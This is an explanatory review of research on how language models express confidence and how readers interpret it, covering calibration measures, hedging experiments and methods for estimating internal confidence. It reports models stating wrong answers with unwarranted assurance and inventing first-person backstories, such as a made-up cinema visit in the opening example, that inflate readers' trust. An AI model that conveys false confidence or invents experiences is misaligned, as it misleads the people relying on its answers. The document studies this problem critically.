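# Calibrating How Language Models Express Confidence to Their Readers

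## What it means for a model to sound as sure as it should

People increasingly ask large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, questions they could not answer themselves. A reply conveys both a claim and a degree of confidence in it, and a model can state a false claim in the tone of an expert. Research on expressed confidence studies how closely the confidence a model conveys matches how often it is right, and how developers can improve the match.

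Take a trivia question: which Michelle Pfeiffer film got a boost from Coolio's song "Gangsta's Paradise"? The right answer is *Dangerous Minds*. Suppose a model's answer is *Batman Returns*. The wording could run in any of these ways:

- "*Batman Returns*. Confidence: 30%."
- "Possibly *Batman Returns*, though I'm really not certain."
- "It was *Batman Returns*. I saw it the week it opened and everyone left the cinema humming that song."

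Each answer makes the same wrong claim. The number and the hedge are explicit markers, which state confidence directly. Words and phrases that weaken or strengthen a claim, such as "possibly" or "certainly", are also called epistemic markers. The cinema story is an implicit marker, which suggests confidence without stating it, as an authoritative tone or a wealth of detail can. The story is made up, since a model cannot have been to a cinema. The question comes from *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), which introduces a method for training a model against a simulated reader and reports that models often add invented backstories of this kind. In the paper, the "speaker" is the model that answers, and the "listener" is the person or second model that judges the answer.

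### From the model's certainty to the reader's decision

Several steps separate a model's certainty from what a reader does with its answer. Internal confidence is an estimate of that certainty, which researchers derive from the model's token probabilities (the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word or word fragment), its internal states, or the agreement among its repeated answers. Expressed confidence is the degree of certainty that the answer's wording conveys. Perceived confidence is the probability the reader assigns to the answer being right after reading it. The reader then decides whether to accept the answer, reject it, or look it up.

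For a reader to make a good decision based on a model's answer, the model's internal confidence has to follow its accuracy, its wording has to follow that confidence, the reader's belief has to follow the wording, and the decision has to follow the belief. The reader's belief can end up far from the model's internal confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustration in which a model's token probabilities assign 0.46 to its answer to a multiple-choice question, while a person who has read only the model's explanation estimates a 0.95 probability that the answer is correct.

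Any one of the four links can fail while the others hold. If a model's internal confidence is wrong, wording that reports it accurately passes the error on. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared the confidence that models assigned to an answer when it appeared as their own with the confidence they assigned when it came from the user. Models assigned similar confidence to their own answers whether they were right or wrong. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer came from the user and as high as 60% when it appeared as the model's own.

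A model's wording can also fail to convey a usable internal signal of confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small chat models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. The spread of the same models' token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than the stated percentages do. The paper calls this a "readout failure" because the information exists in the model but doesn't reach the generated text. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar mismatch across 30 models and ten tasks. On average, reported and internal confidence were only weakly associated from answer to answer, though the association was stronger on easier items.

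Even a speaker who judges its own confidence well and reports it candidly depends on how people interpret its words. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) surveys studies in which people used and interpreted "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats perceived confidence as a distribution over readers instead of a single number. It uses a Beta distribution, a flexible curve on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The mean, α/(α+β), gives the typical reader's belief, and the sum α+β captures how far readers agree. A sentence that half its readers take as 30% and half as 90% has the same mean as one that everybody takes as 60%, but it communicates much less clearly.

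Steyvers and colleagues showed people answers with low-, medium- and high-confidence wording, then kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's token probabilities. In those cases, people judged the model's accuracy better, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most of them lacked the expertise to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants who overrode the model were right 33% of the time, against 39% for the model on the same questions. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports a related result among people who use LLMs for health information. Messages about the risks changed how much they trusted the models, but not how confident they felt in deciding when to rely on them.

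### Why the wording matters so much

A listener who remembers *Dangerous Minds* can ignore the cinema story and reject the answer, but Stengel-Eskin and colleagues have in mind a listener who does not know the film and has little to go on except how the answer sounds. A track record would help only if the listener learned whether past answers were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants without such feedback were as likely to be persuaded by a model that had been wrong in the last four trials as by one that had been right in all four.

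The standard account of how people read meaning into wording comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) argues that conversation is usually cooperative and that participants expect one another to contribute what its purpose requires. Grice called this the Cooperative Principle and spelled it out in maxims under four headings. Under Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs and, though Grice was less sure of this, no more. Under Quality, they should not say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. Under Relation, they should be relevant, and under Manner, they should be clear, brief and orderly.

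Listeners use these expectations to infer what a speaker leaves unsaid. In one of Grice's examples, A is planning a holiday in France and asks where a friend lives. B replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." The reply is less informative than A needs, but A assumes that B is still cooperating. A therefore concludes that B does not know the town, because naming one would have meant speaking without adequate evidence. Conversely, if a speaker names *Batman Returns* outright, a listener who assumes cooperation concludes that the speaker has good grounds for the answer.

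Philosophers disagree about how good those grounds must be. Benton points out in *Gricean Quality* that Grice's wording, read literally, does not even require belief, since a speaker could have some evidence for a claim and still suspend judgement. Benton argues that the maxim only makes sense if a flat assertion requires knowledge. People treat "Is it so?" and "Do you know whether it is so?" as practically the same question, and they accept "I don't know" as a relevant reply to either. If anything less than knowledge entitled a speaker to assert, that reply would be irrelevant. Other philosophers hold that the standard varies with the needs of the conversation. On Benton's reading, a chatbot that states a guess without hedging breaks the maxim even when the guess is right, and a hedge or an "I don't know" is the cooperative response.

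Grice also noted that a speaker who breaks a maxim "quietly and unostentatiously" is liable to mislead, because the listener goes on drawing the usual conclusions. An unhedged hallucination (a fluent, invented falsehood) fits that description, even if there is no intention to deceive. He also observed that when a speaker volunteers that a claim is certain and then piles up evidence for it, the listener may begin to wonder whether the speaker is really so sure. Readers could treat the cinema story with the same suspicion, but experiments suggest that they mostly do not, and that longer explanations raise their confidence.

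People guard against bad information by weighing the reliability of the source and the plausibility of the content, which psychologists call epistemic vigilance. Ulmer and colleagues argue that both checks work poorly on an LLM because users see only the response, not the reasoning or intent behind it, and often lack the background knowledge to judge whether the content is plausible. The paper cites a March 2025 *Columbia Journalism Review* test in which chatbots had to identify news articles from snippets. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. A reader who assumed that unhedged answers were well supported would have been misled most of the time.

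### Measuring the fit

Calibration and discrimination both matter, and they are easy to confuse. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high that confidence is on average.

Imagine that a model answers 100 questions. It attaches 90% confidence to 60 of its answers, and 45 of those are right. It attaches 60% to the other 40, and 20 of those are right. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups. Accuracy is 75% in the larger group and 50% in the smaller, so:

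ECE = 0.6 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.50 − 0.60| = 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13

The absolute values hide the direction of the error. This model is overconfident throughout, but an equally underconfident one would score the same.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The model has 65 right answers and 35 wrong ones, so there are 2,275 possible pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 900 of them (45 × 20), the wrong answer in 300 (20 × 15), and the remaining 1,075 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (900 + 537.5) / 2,275, or about 0.63. A score of 1 would mean perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The treatment of ties matters when confidence takes only a few values. The formula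 that Steyvers and colleagues print gives ties no credit and would score this model at 0.40.

Now suppose that the wording of the answers is uniformly assured, and a listener hears every one of them as 95% sure. Overall accuracy is 65%, so the listener's ECE is 0.30. Every pair is a tie, and AUROC falls to 0.5. The model had some idea of which answers were weak, and none of it reached the listener. Other ways of assigning confidence to the same 100 answers show how independent the two measures are:

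| Confidence for the group of 60 / the group of 40 | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 60% (the model) | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| 95% / 95% (the listener) | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 65% / 65% | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 75% / 50% | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| 45% / 30% | 0.26 | 0.63 |

Reporting 65% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated if 65% of the answers are right, but it doesn't help readers decide which answers to trust. Halving the model's confidence scores doubles its expected calibration error (ECE) but doesn't change its discrimination, because the answers stay in the same order.

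Steyvers and colleagues measured this kind of loss in people. Token probabilities from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models, gave AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap, and the corresponding difference in ECE the calibration gap.

Published figures need careful reading because papers use these measures differently. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues describe a higher AUROC as better calibration, though strictly it is better discrimination. They also compute ECE without weighting the groups by size. In the example, this only changes ECE from 0.13 to 0.125, but when nearly all answers fall into one group, a few answers in the other groups can dominate an unweighted average.

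### Three targets that people confuse

"Well-calibrated wording" can mean confidence that matches accuracy, wording that matches internal confidence, or wording that leaves the listener with the right belief. A method can succeed at one of these and fail at another.

Matching accuracy is calibration in the ordinary sense, and correct answers are the yardstick. Matching internal confidence is faithfulness, and it makes no reference to the truth. If the model in the example is 90% sure internally of its 60 strongest answers and attaches 90% to them, it is faithful, and still overconfident by 15 points. Training could teach it to attach 75% to those answers without changing its internal confidence. It would then be calibrated and unfaithful. (The word has a rival use: for Yeh and colleagues, confidence is faithful when learning the truth causes readers little surprise.)

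A model can be faithful without using words as people do. It might attach "perhaps" to claims it is nearly sure of, and if it did so consistently, a reader could in principle learn the habit. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models and 11 datasets. For each marker, they averaged the model's internal confidence over the sentences containing it, estimating that confidence from how rarely fresh answers to the same question contradicted the sentence. They then checked whether the averages held for new sentences. For GPT-5, a marker's average differed from the internal confidence of those sentences by 0.11 within the same task and by 0.26 on a different one. Most models kept their markers in a fairly stable order across tasks, but much of that stability came from counting unhedged sentences as a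 marker. Without them, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B dropped from 0.88 to 0.27. A reader who had learned what "perhaps" means in a model's answers about one subject would therefore have to relearn it for another.

Listener-aware training aims to leave the listener with the right belief. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues describe this as inducing a calibrated distribution in the listener, whereas earlier work sought one in the speaker's own outputs. Implicit markers therefore matter too, because a cinema story affects a listener's belief whether or not the model also states a percentage. Success also depends on the audience. If readers reliably added 20 points to any stated confidence, a model would have to state 55% to leave them at 75%, and its number would then match neither its accuracy nor its internal confidence. Real readers do not all err by the same amount, so wording that corrects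 one reader's belief may distort another's.

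## Which signals of confidence readers act on

Wording can give readers the right belief only if it contains signals they respond to. To find those signals, researchers change one feature of an answer, keep the rest as constant as they can, and record what people believe or do. Their experiments show that ordinary answers often mislead readers. People respond strongly to hedges, but most answers contain none, and readers treat an unhedged answer as a confident one.

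### What readers take from an ordinary explanation

Steyvers and colleagues recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States to judge answers from three models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects at levels from high school to professional exams. GPT-4o (the smaller "mini" version, according to the methods section) answered trivia questions in a few words. The researchers picked 350 multiple-choice questions for each of the first two models and 336 trivia questions for GPT-4o, chosen so that the model's internal confidence varied widely. This made the trivia set much harder than the 5,000 questions it came from. GPT-4o got 63% of the set right, compared with 85% of the 5,000.

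Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's explanations, but no probabilities, and estimated the chance that each of the model's answers was right. In the first experiment, 122 people read default explanations, the kind a model writes when simply asked to explain its answer.

Readers believed the multiple-choice answers far too readily. Their ECE was higher than the model's own by 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM 2, mainly because they gave high probabilities to answers that were often wrong. For the trivia questions, the calibration gap was only 0.02, even though GPT-4o's internal probabilities tended to be too low and its readers' estimates were often too high. An overconfidence error, which counts only the cases where confidence exceeds accuracy, was 0.008 for GPT-4o's probabilities and 0.084 for its readers' estimates.

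The discrimination gap was large for all three models, at 0.16 in AUROC for GPT-3.5, 0.14 for PaLM 2 and 0.19 for GPT-4o. When readers then answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time.

Familiarity with the subject made little difference. Among people who read GPT-3.5's answers, those who rated their own expertise in a topic above 50% had an AUROC of 0.600, against 0.579 for the rest, with no statistical support for a real difference. The two groups' ECEs were nearly identical. The participants were members of the public rating their own expertise, so a physicist reading an explanation about physics might do better.

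### Hedges and boosters

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the confidence and length of explanations that 179 people read. The model expressed low, medium or high confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure"), and the text was long, short, or just a sentence giving the answer and the degree of confidence. Each question appeared in all nine combinations, spread across different participants.

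Readers gave higher probabilities after "somewhat sure" than after "not sure", and higher still after "sure", for all three models. The Bayes factor for each step was above 100. A Bayes factor measures how much better the data fit a real difference than no difference, and anything above 10 counts as strong evidence. But readers varied in how they responded. Across the nine styles, the average correlation between two participants' ratings was about 0.55 for the multiple-choice questions and 0.34 for the trivia.

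The prompt for the hedged texts asked the model to explain why it was not sure, and the model sometimes produced a different argument as well as adding hedges. One question was about two carts that collide and stick together. The right answer was that they have the same velocity, but in its short, low-confidence explanation GPT-3.5 argued that the velocities might differ and endorsed another option. That argument gave readers a better reason to doubt the answer than the phrase "I am not sure" did.

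Steyvers and colleagues partly addressed this problem in a further experiment with 81 people. The model rewrote its default explanation to sound less or more sure, so the underlying argument had less room to change. The results were similar. The one-sentence style in the second experiment also helps, because it contains no argument.

To estimate how much readers would gain if the model's wording followed its internal confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings where the two already matched. For GPT-3.5, they counted "not sure" as a match for answers with a probability up to 0.65, "somewhat sure" for those between 0.65 and 0.75, and "sure" for those above 0.75.

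| | Model's own probabilities | Readers, default explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| ECE, PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| ECE, GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| AUROC, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| AUROC, PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| AUROC, GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Matched wording closed about two thirds of the discrimination gap for GPT-3.5, half for GPT-4o and a third for PaLM 2. It closed about 70% of the calibration gap for GPT-3.5 and half of it for PaLM 2. Readers of GPT-4o ended up better calibrated than the model's own probabilities, which were too low. The three rough phrases happened to bring readers' confidence closer to the model's actual accuracy than an exact report of those probabilities would have.

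These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data. Across every pair of cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5's readers had an average ECE of 0.203 and an average AUROC of 0.649, which is a smaller improvement over the default explanations.

### An answer with no marker

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) isolated the epistemic marker more completely by hiding the answer. Participants imagined playing a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin. They saw a difficult question, such as what the capital of Palau is, and only the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's...". They then chose between relying on Marvin and looking the answer up later. Twenty-five people each made 106 such choices.

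People relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when its reply expressed certainty with a booster, and about as often when the reply had no marker at all ("The answer is..."). When the reply contained a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

Readers already took the bare statement as a sign that Marvin knew, as Benton's account of assertion would predict, so a booster could add little. This matters because bare statements are the default. When Zhou and colleagues put ordinary multiple-choice questions to nine models available in 2023, about 5% of the answers included any epistemic marker. A developer who only removed false boosters from a model would therefore leave most of the misleading confidence in place. The paper recommends that models hedge without prompting and keep plain statements for answers they are confident about.

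The experiment probably overstates how much a hedge matters in everyday use. Participants had only the hedge to go on, without an answer or explanation, and they usually knew nothing about the subject. In a real reply, the rest of the text also influences readers. Some participants relied on expressions of middling certainty, while others did not.

Readers' preferences may also discourage models from hedging. Zhou and colleagues examined datasets of people's choices between two responses, which developers use to train models. Annotators preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than boosted ones. They slightly preferred plain texts to boosted ones. This evidence is correlational, and the hedged responses may have been worse in other respects.

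The form of the hedge may also matter. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared first-person hedges with impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but..." in a preregistered experiment with 404 participants. First-person hedges lowered people's confidence in the system, made them less likely to agree with its answers, and raised the accuracy of their own answers. According to an exploratory analysis, accuracy rose because people accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

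Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear", had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This doesn't show that "I'm not sure" works better than an impersonal hedge, because one effect can reach significance and another miss it even when the true difference between them is small. Kim and colleagues conclude that the exact wording matters and that developers should test it on users before release.

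Steyvers and colleagues found no such gain in accuracy, probably because a hedge is more useful to people who know enough to act on their doubt.

### After a confident mistake

Zhou and colleagues also tested what happens when people learn whether Marvin was right. In three further versions of the game, participants played 50 rounds with full answers and feedback after each choice. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored nothing. The researchers recruited 25 new participants for each version, then removed the lowest-scoring fifth to exclude people who were not taking part seriously.

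In the first version, Marvin used boosters with right answers and hedges with wrong ones. People learned the pattern within about 20 rounds, and after that they relied on 99% of the boosted answers and about 1% of the hedged ones. Over the whole game, they made the right choice 97% of the time. They were unlikely to know the capitals themselves, so they must have been using the boosters and hedges.

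In the overconfident version, Marvin attached boosters to five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, but the markers were entirely reliable in the remaining 30. Participants accepted the confident mistakes 73% of the time. They chose correctly in 76% of the early rounds and only 86% of the later ones. In the underconfident version, Marvin hedged on five right answers instead. Participants chose correctly in 66% of the early rounds and 98% of the later ones.

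The experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* found that overconfidence led to poorer decisions over 30 rounds. The paper describes this as long-term harm, but the finding is narrower than a lasting loss of trust. Participants in the overconfident version also relied on hedged answers more often (9% of the time, against a baseline of 3%), although all of those answers were wrong. If they had just stopped trusting Marvin, they would have relied on it less for every kind of answer. It seems more likely that the false boosters made participants distinguish less between boosters and hedges.

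Ulmer and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who speak confidently are more persuasive at first but lose more credibility than people who hedge when they turn out to be wrong. This can happen only if the reader discovers the mistake. Players in the game were shown the right answer after every round, but chatbot users often never learn it.

### Hedges in other languages

Every participant in the Marvin experiments lived in the United States. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports a similar task with bilingual speakers of English and French, German or Japanese, 45 for each pair of languages. Each person judged the openings of replies to 30 geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Because the same people judged replies in both languages, differences between the languages could not come from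 one group being more trusting than another.

The openings came mostly from real model outputs. For each language, the researchers used five strong, fifteen moderate and five weak expressions, plus five plain statements. French markers had roughly the same effect as English ones. German boosters led to less reliance than English boosters. In Japanese, people relied more on replies with any marker, including hedges.

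One explanation, from earlier work in linguistics, is that Japanese speakers hedge as a matter of course, so a Japanese hedge reveals less about whether the speaker is unsure. The equivalent of "I think it's X" was one of GPT-4o's most common Japanese hedges. When Rathi and colleagues asked the model to include a marker of confidence, it hedged in 59% of its Japanese responses, whereas 96% of its English ones contained a moderate or strong expression of confidence. Readers discounted the extra hedges, so hedging more often in Japanese does not show that the model was safer in that language.

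The paper defines overreliance risk as the share of boosted answers that are wrong multiplied by the share of boosted replies that people rely on.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on boosted replies | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Boosted GPT-4o answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Overreliance risk, GPT-4o | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |
| Overreliance risk, Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 34% | 48% | 55% |

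For GPT-4o, the risk in Japanese was nearly 1.6 times the risk in English. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, made far more confident errors in every language.

The measure gives the risk once a model has used a booster but leaves out how often that happens, so it can't show which language has the most misleading answers overall. The error rates come from MMLU questions, but the reliance rates come from geography. Multiplying them assumes that people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones. That held in the experiment, where participants saw no answers, but a reader who knows something about the subject would reject some of the wrong ones. The English column averages all three groups of bilinguals, which makes it a poor baseline for any one of them. Against that average, for example, French boosters look much weaker than English ones, though the comparison within individuals found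 little difference.

English speakers here relied on boosted replies 66% of the time, well below the nearly 90% in the original Marvin game, though the two experiments used different participants and phrases. The order of the signals looks more dependable than the exact percentages, because in both experiments people relied on boosted replies far more than on hedged ones, and on plain statements about as much as on boosted ones or more.

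### Stated numbers

Neither Steyvers and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues showed their participants a stated percentage, which seems the obvious alternative to a word as vague as "possible". Much of what researchers know about how people read such numbers comes from studies of communication between people.

The studies that Ulmer and colleagues survey give some support to expressing confidence in numbers. Speakers tend to prefer words for expressing uncertainty, while listeners tend to prefer numbers. People also interpret the same word differently depending on the subject. They took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common. They also took verbal expressions to mean higher probabilities when the event was frequent.

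Stating confidence as a number can also mislead readers. People usually take a multiple of five, such as 65%, as an approximation, but assume that someone who says 52% has some basis for being exact. A model can print 83% without any such basis, so it may seem more precise than it is. People who are less comfortable with numbers may also misread them.

Zhou and colleagues cite one direct test of numbers from an AI system, by Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023), and report that its results agree with theirs. People recovered after the system had been underconfident but struggled to recover after it had been overconfident. If so, the after-effects of confident mistakes do not depend on whether the model expresses its confidence in words or percentages. Whether to put the number in the text or display it in the chatbot's interface still needs to be tested with real users.

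### Length

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues also used the nine styles to test whether people believe longer answers more. Long explanations typically had 115 words for GPT-3.5, 64 for PaLM 2 and 95 for GPT-4o. Short explanations had 24 to 34 words, and single-sentence answers had about nine.

Readers were more confident in the short explanations than in the single sentences (Bayes factor above 100), and more confident still in the long ones (Bayes factor of 25). But they did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with single sentences, and there was moderate evidence of no difference.

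Length is a clear case of an implicit marker, because the researchers varied it separately from the stated level of confidence and readers were still more inclined to believe longer explanations. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read the explanations shallowly and used length as a shortcut. They cite similar findings, including an experiment on academic peer review in which people found longer reviews more persuasive even when those reviews contained no more information.

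It is less clear what readers were responding to. A short explanation includes a reason that a single sentence lacks, and readers may be right to give that reason some weight. Comparing short explanations with long ones is a better test of length, but the long ones also contained more steps and more technical detail, such as an appeal to the conservation of momentum. A version padded with empty words would show whether length matters on its own.

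A model might open with an honest "I'm not sure" and follow it with four paragraphs of explanation, which would raise the reader's confidence in the answer again. Training that controls only the opening phrase would not prevent this.

### Tone

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied whether a confident tone makes people less critical of a model's reasoning. They recruited 800 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person saw one picture with a description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Each of the 400 situations appeared once with the source dataset's verdict and once with the opposite verdict.

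The reasoning was either sound or had one deliberate flaw. To create the flaw, the researchers removed a necessary step (an omission), made the reasoning contradict itself, or added a detail that was not in the picture or description (a hallucination). They then changed the tone by substituting words. The hedged version used words such as "might" and "possibly", the neutral one "likely" and "suggests", and the confident one "definitely", "clear" and "it is evident that". Participants first reported whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

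| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

People's odds of reporting an error were about 39% lower with a confident tone than with a neutral one (a coefficient of −0.49 in the statistical model). Agreement and trust hardly changed.

The percentages in the first column appear to include false alarms, where people reported an error in sound reasoning. They average 46% across the three tones, which is too low for flawed chains alone, since participants reported an error in 58% of those and 15.5% of the sound ones on average. Some of the drop could therefore come from people objecting less often in general, rather than becoming worse at spotting flaws. However, Park and colleagues find the largest effect for omissions, which suggests that people did miss more of them.

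Participants noticed fewer errors when the tone was confident, but their trust ratings did not change. On flawed reasoning, participants who missed the error gave an average trust rating of 3.12, and those who caught it gave 1.99. If a confident tone makes an extra 6.5% of readers miss an error, average trust should rise by only about 0.07 points (0.065 × 1.13). An experiment of this size could not reliably detect such a small change, so the unchanged ratings don't rule out some extra trust among the readers who missed an error because of the tone.

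The fixed question order also affects how far the result applies to everyday use. Everyone had to look for an error before rating their trust, which ordinary readers have no particular reason to do. Even when asked to look, people missed about 60% of the omissions.

The paper calls this an experiment on tone, but it varied explicit epistemic markers, in the form of boosters such as "definitely" and "it is evident that". The result shows that boosters within a piece of reasoning can make readers less critical, even when they are attached to individual steps and not to the final answer. An answer can also sound expert because of its vocabulary, structure or apparent familiarity with the subject, but the experiment does not show whether this has the same effect without boosters. To test that, researchers would need to vary these features while keeping the epistemic markers the same.

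### Detail, fluency and invented experience

The cinema story from the *Batman Returns* example combines several implicit markers. It adds detail, reads smoothly and is told as first-hand experience. Experiments on related questions give some idea of how each marker might work.

The hallucinations in the experiment by Park and colleagues were invented details, and they made the model less convincing. Average trust fell from 3.23 for sound reasoning to 2.22, and agreement fell from 4.21 to 3.38. But participants could check the details against the picture and description in front of them, and they caught 66% of the hallucinations. Readers can't check the cinema story this way, because nothing in the question contradicts it. Invented detail may hurt a speaker's credibility when listeners can check it and help when they can't, though this experiment tested only the first case.

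*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) offers observational evidence about fluency. Evaluators rated answers from several anonymised models over three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. They often confused separate qualities, such as correctness and relevance. As the material became denser, they relied more on surface features and let well-written wrong answers pass. The researchers changed the tasks and rating forms between rounds and did not compare fluent and clumsy versions of the same answer, so the pattern may be due to fluency, tiredness or the difficulty of checking the content.

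Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied more on a system when it seemed more human. An invented experience, such as a story about a trip to the cinema, would make a model seem more human. But speaking in the first person does not always raise belief, since the first-person hedges that Kim and colleagues tested lowered it. The experience the model claims to have had may be what matters. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' test with people compares the answers of whole models, so it cannot isolate the effect of a backstory either.

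The causal evidence is strongest for hedges, which reduced belief or reliance in several experiments with different tasks. The evidence for length is good, although the longer explanations also had more detail. Boosters have a less consistent effect. Adding them to a plainly stated answer makes little difference, but they seem to make readers less critical of the reasoning behind it. Authority, fluency, detail or a backstory could plausibly influence readers too, but none of these experiments varied one of them while holding the others and the epistemic markers fixed.

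## How to tell whether a model's wording matches what it knows

Hedging helps readers only if the model tends to hedge on the answers it gets wrong. Researchers can't judge that from a single reply, so they check it over hundreds of questions. For each question, they need an estimate of the model's internal confidence, a score for how confident the wording sounds, and a record of whether the answer was right.

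### Estimating internal confidence

A model can answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter. Researchers record the probability it assigns to each of A, B, C and D being the next token, rescale the four probabilities to add up to 1, and use the chosen letter's probability as the model's confidence. Confidence is harder to measure for open-ended answers, because the probability of an answer such as *Dangerous Minds* is split among all the ways of phrasing it.

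A method called P(True) avoids this problem. Researchers show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and read the probability the model assigns to the token "true".

Someone who can see only the model's text can ask it the same question many times and check how often the answers agree. In Liu and Cohan's version, a second model checks whether new responses contradict the original answer. If three of ten name a different film, the confidence is 0.7.

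Semantic entropy is a related measure. It groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely the probability spreads over the groups. Suppose three groups have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Then:

entropy = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

A single group with all the probability would score 0, and three equal groups would score 1.10, so higher entropy means lower confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* prints an approximation that gives every group the same weight. Applied literally to this example, it would score the uneven split at 1.34 and the even one at 1.10, so the even split would wrongly appear more confident.

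Researchers with access to a model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) can also train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from those numbers whether the model's answer is right.

| Measure | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | One pass through the model and access to its probabilities | Uncertainty in open answers or earlier reasoning |
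| P(True) | A further query and access to probabilities | Bias towards answers that appear to be the model's own |
| Agreement among samples | Repeated responses and a way to compare their meanings | Mistakes the model makes every time |
| Probes | Access to activations and labelled examples | Whether the model uses the information the probe finds |

All of these measures are proxies. Token probabilities can themselves be badly calibrated, so a mismatch with the wording doesn't show which is miscalibrated. Diagnosing the problem therefore also requires the correct answers.

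### Scoring the wording

Confidence is easiest to score when the model states it as a number. Some studies offer the model verbal labels instead, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* assigns seven labels evenly spaced values from 0 ("very low") to 1 ("very high"). The even spacing is a convention, and readers may not take "somewhat high" to mean 67%.

For ordinary prose, researchers usually have a second model rate how decisive each passage sounds. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) gave this second model example phrases with scores based on how people perceive them. Its ratings of short texts correlated at 0.88 with human ratings, but agreement was weaker on long texts.

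Another approach is to use the model's own accuracy. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) defines the confidence of a phrase as the accuracy of the model's answers that contain it, regardless of what the phrase means to people. If a model gets 60% of its "fairly certain" answers right, "fairly certain" counts as 60% confidence.

The way a model is asked to express its confidence can change how overconfident it appears. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 450 short logic stories. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one, and the question is whether it is in the blue one. In 300 of the stories, there was not enough information to answer. The model was wrongly certain in 14% of these when it completed a sentence in words,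 in 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and in 80% when it gave a score from 1 to 5.

Only a 5 counted as certain, so the model was choosing the top of the scale. But the prompt may explain part of the 80%. The model had to rate how confident it was about the answer to a yes/no question, and it could be entirely confident that the story leaves the answer open.

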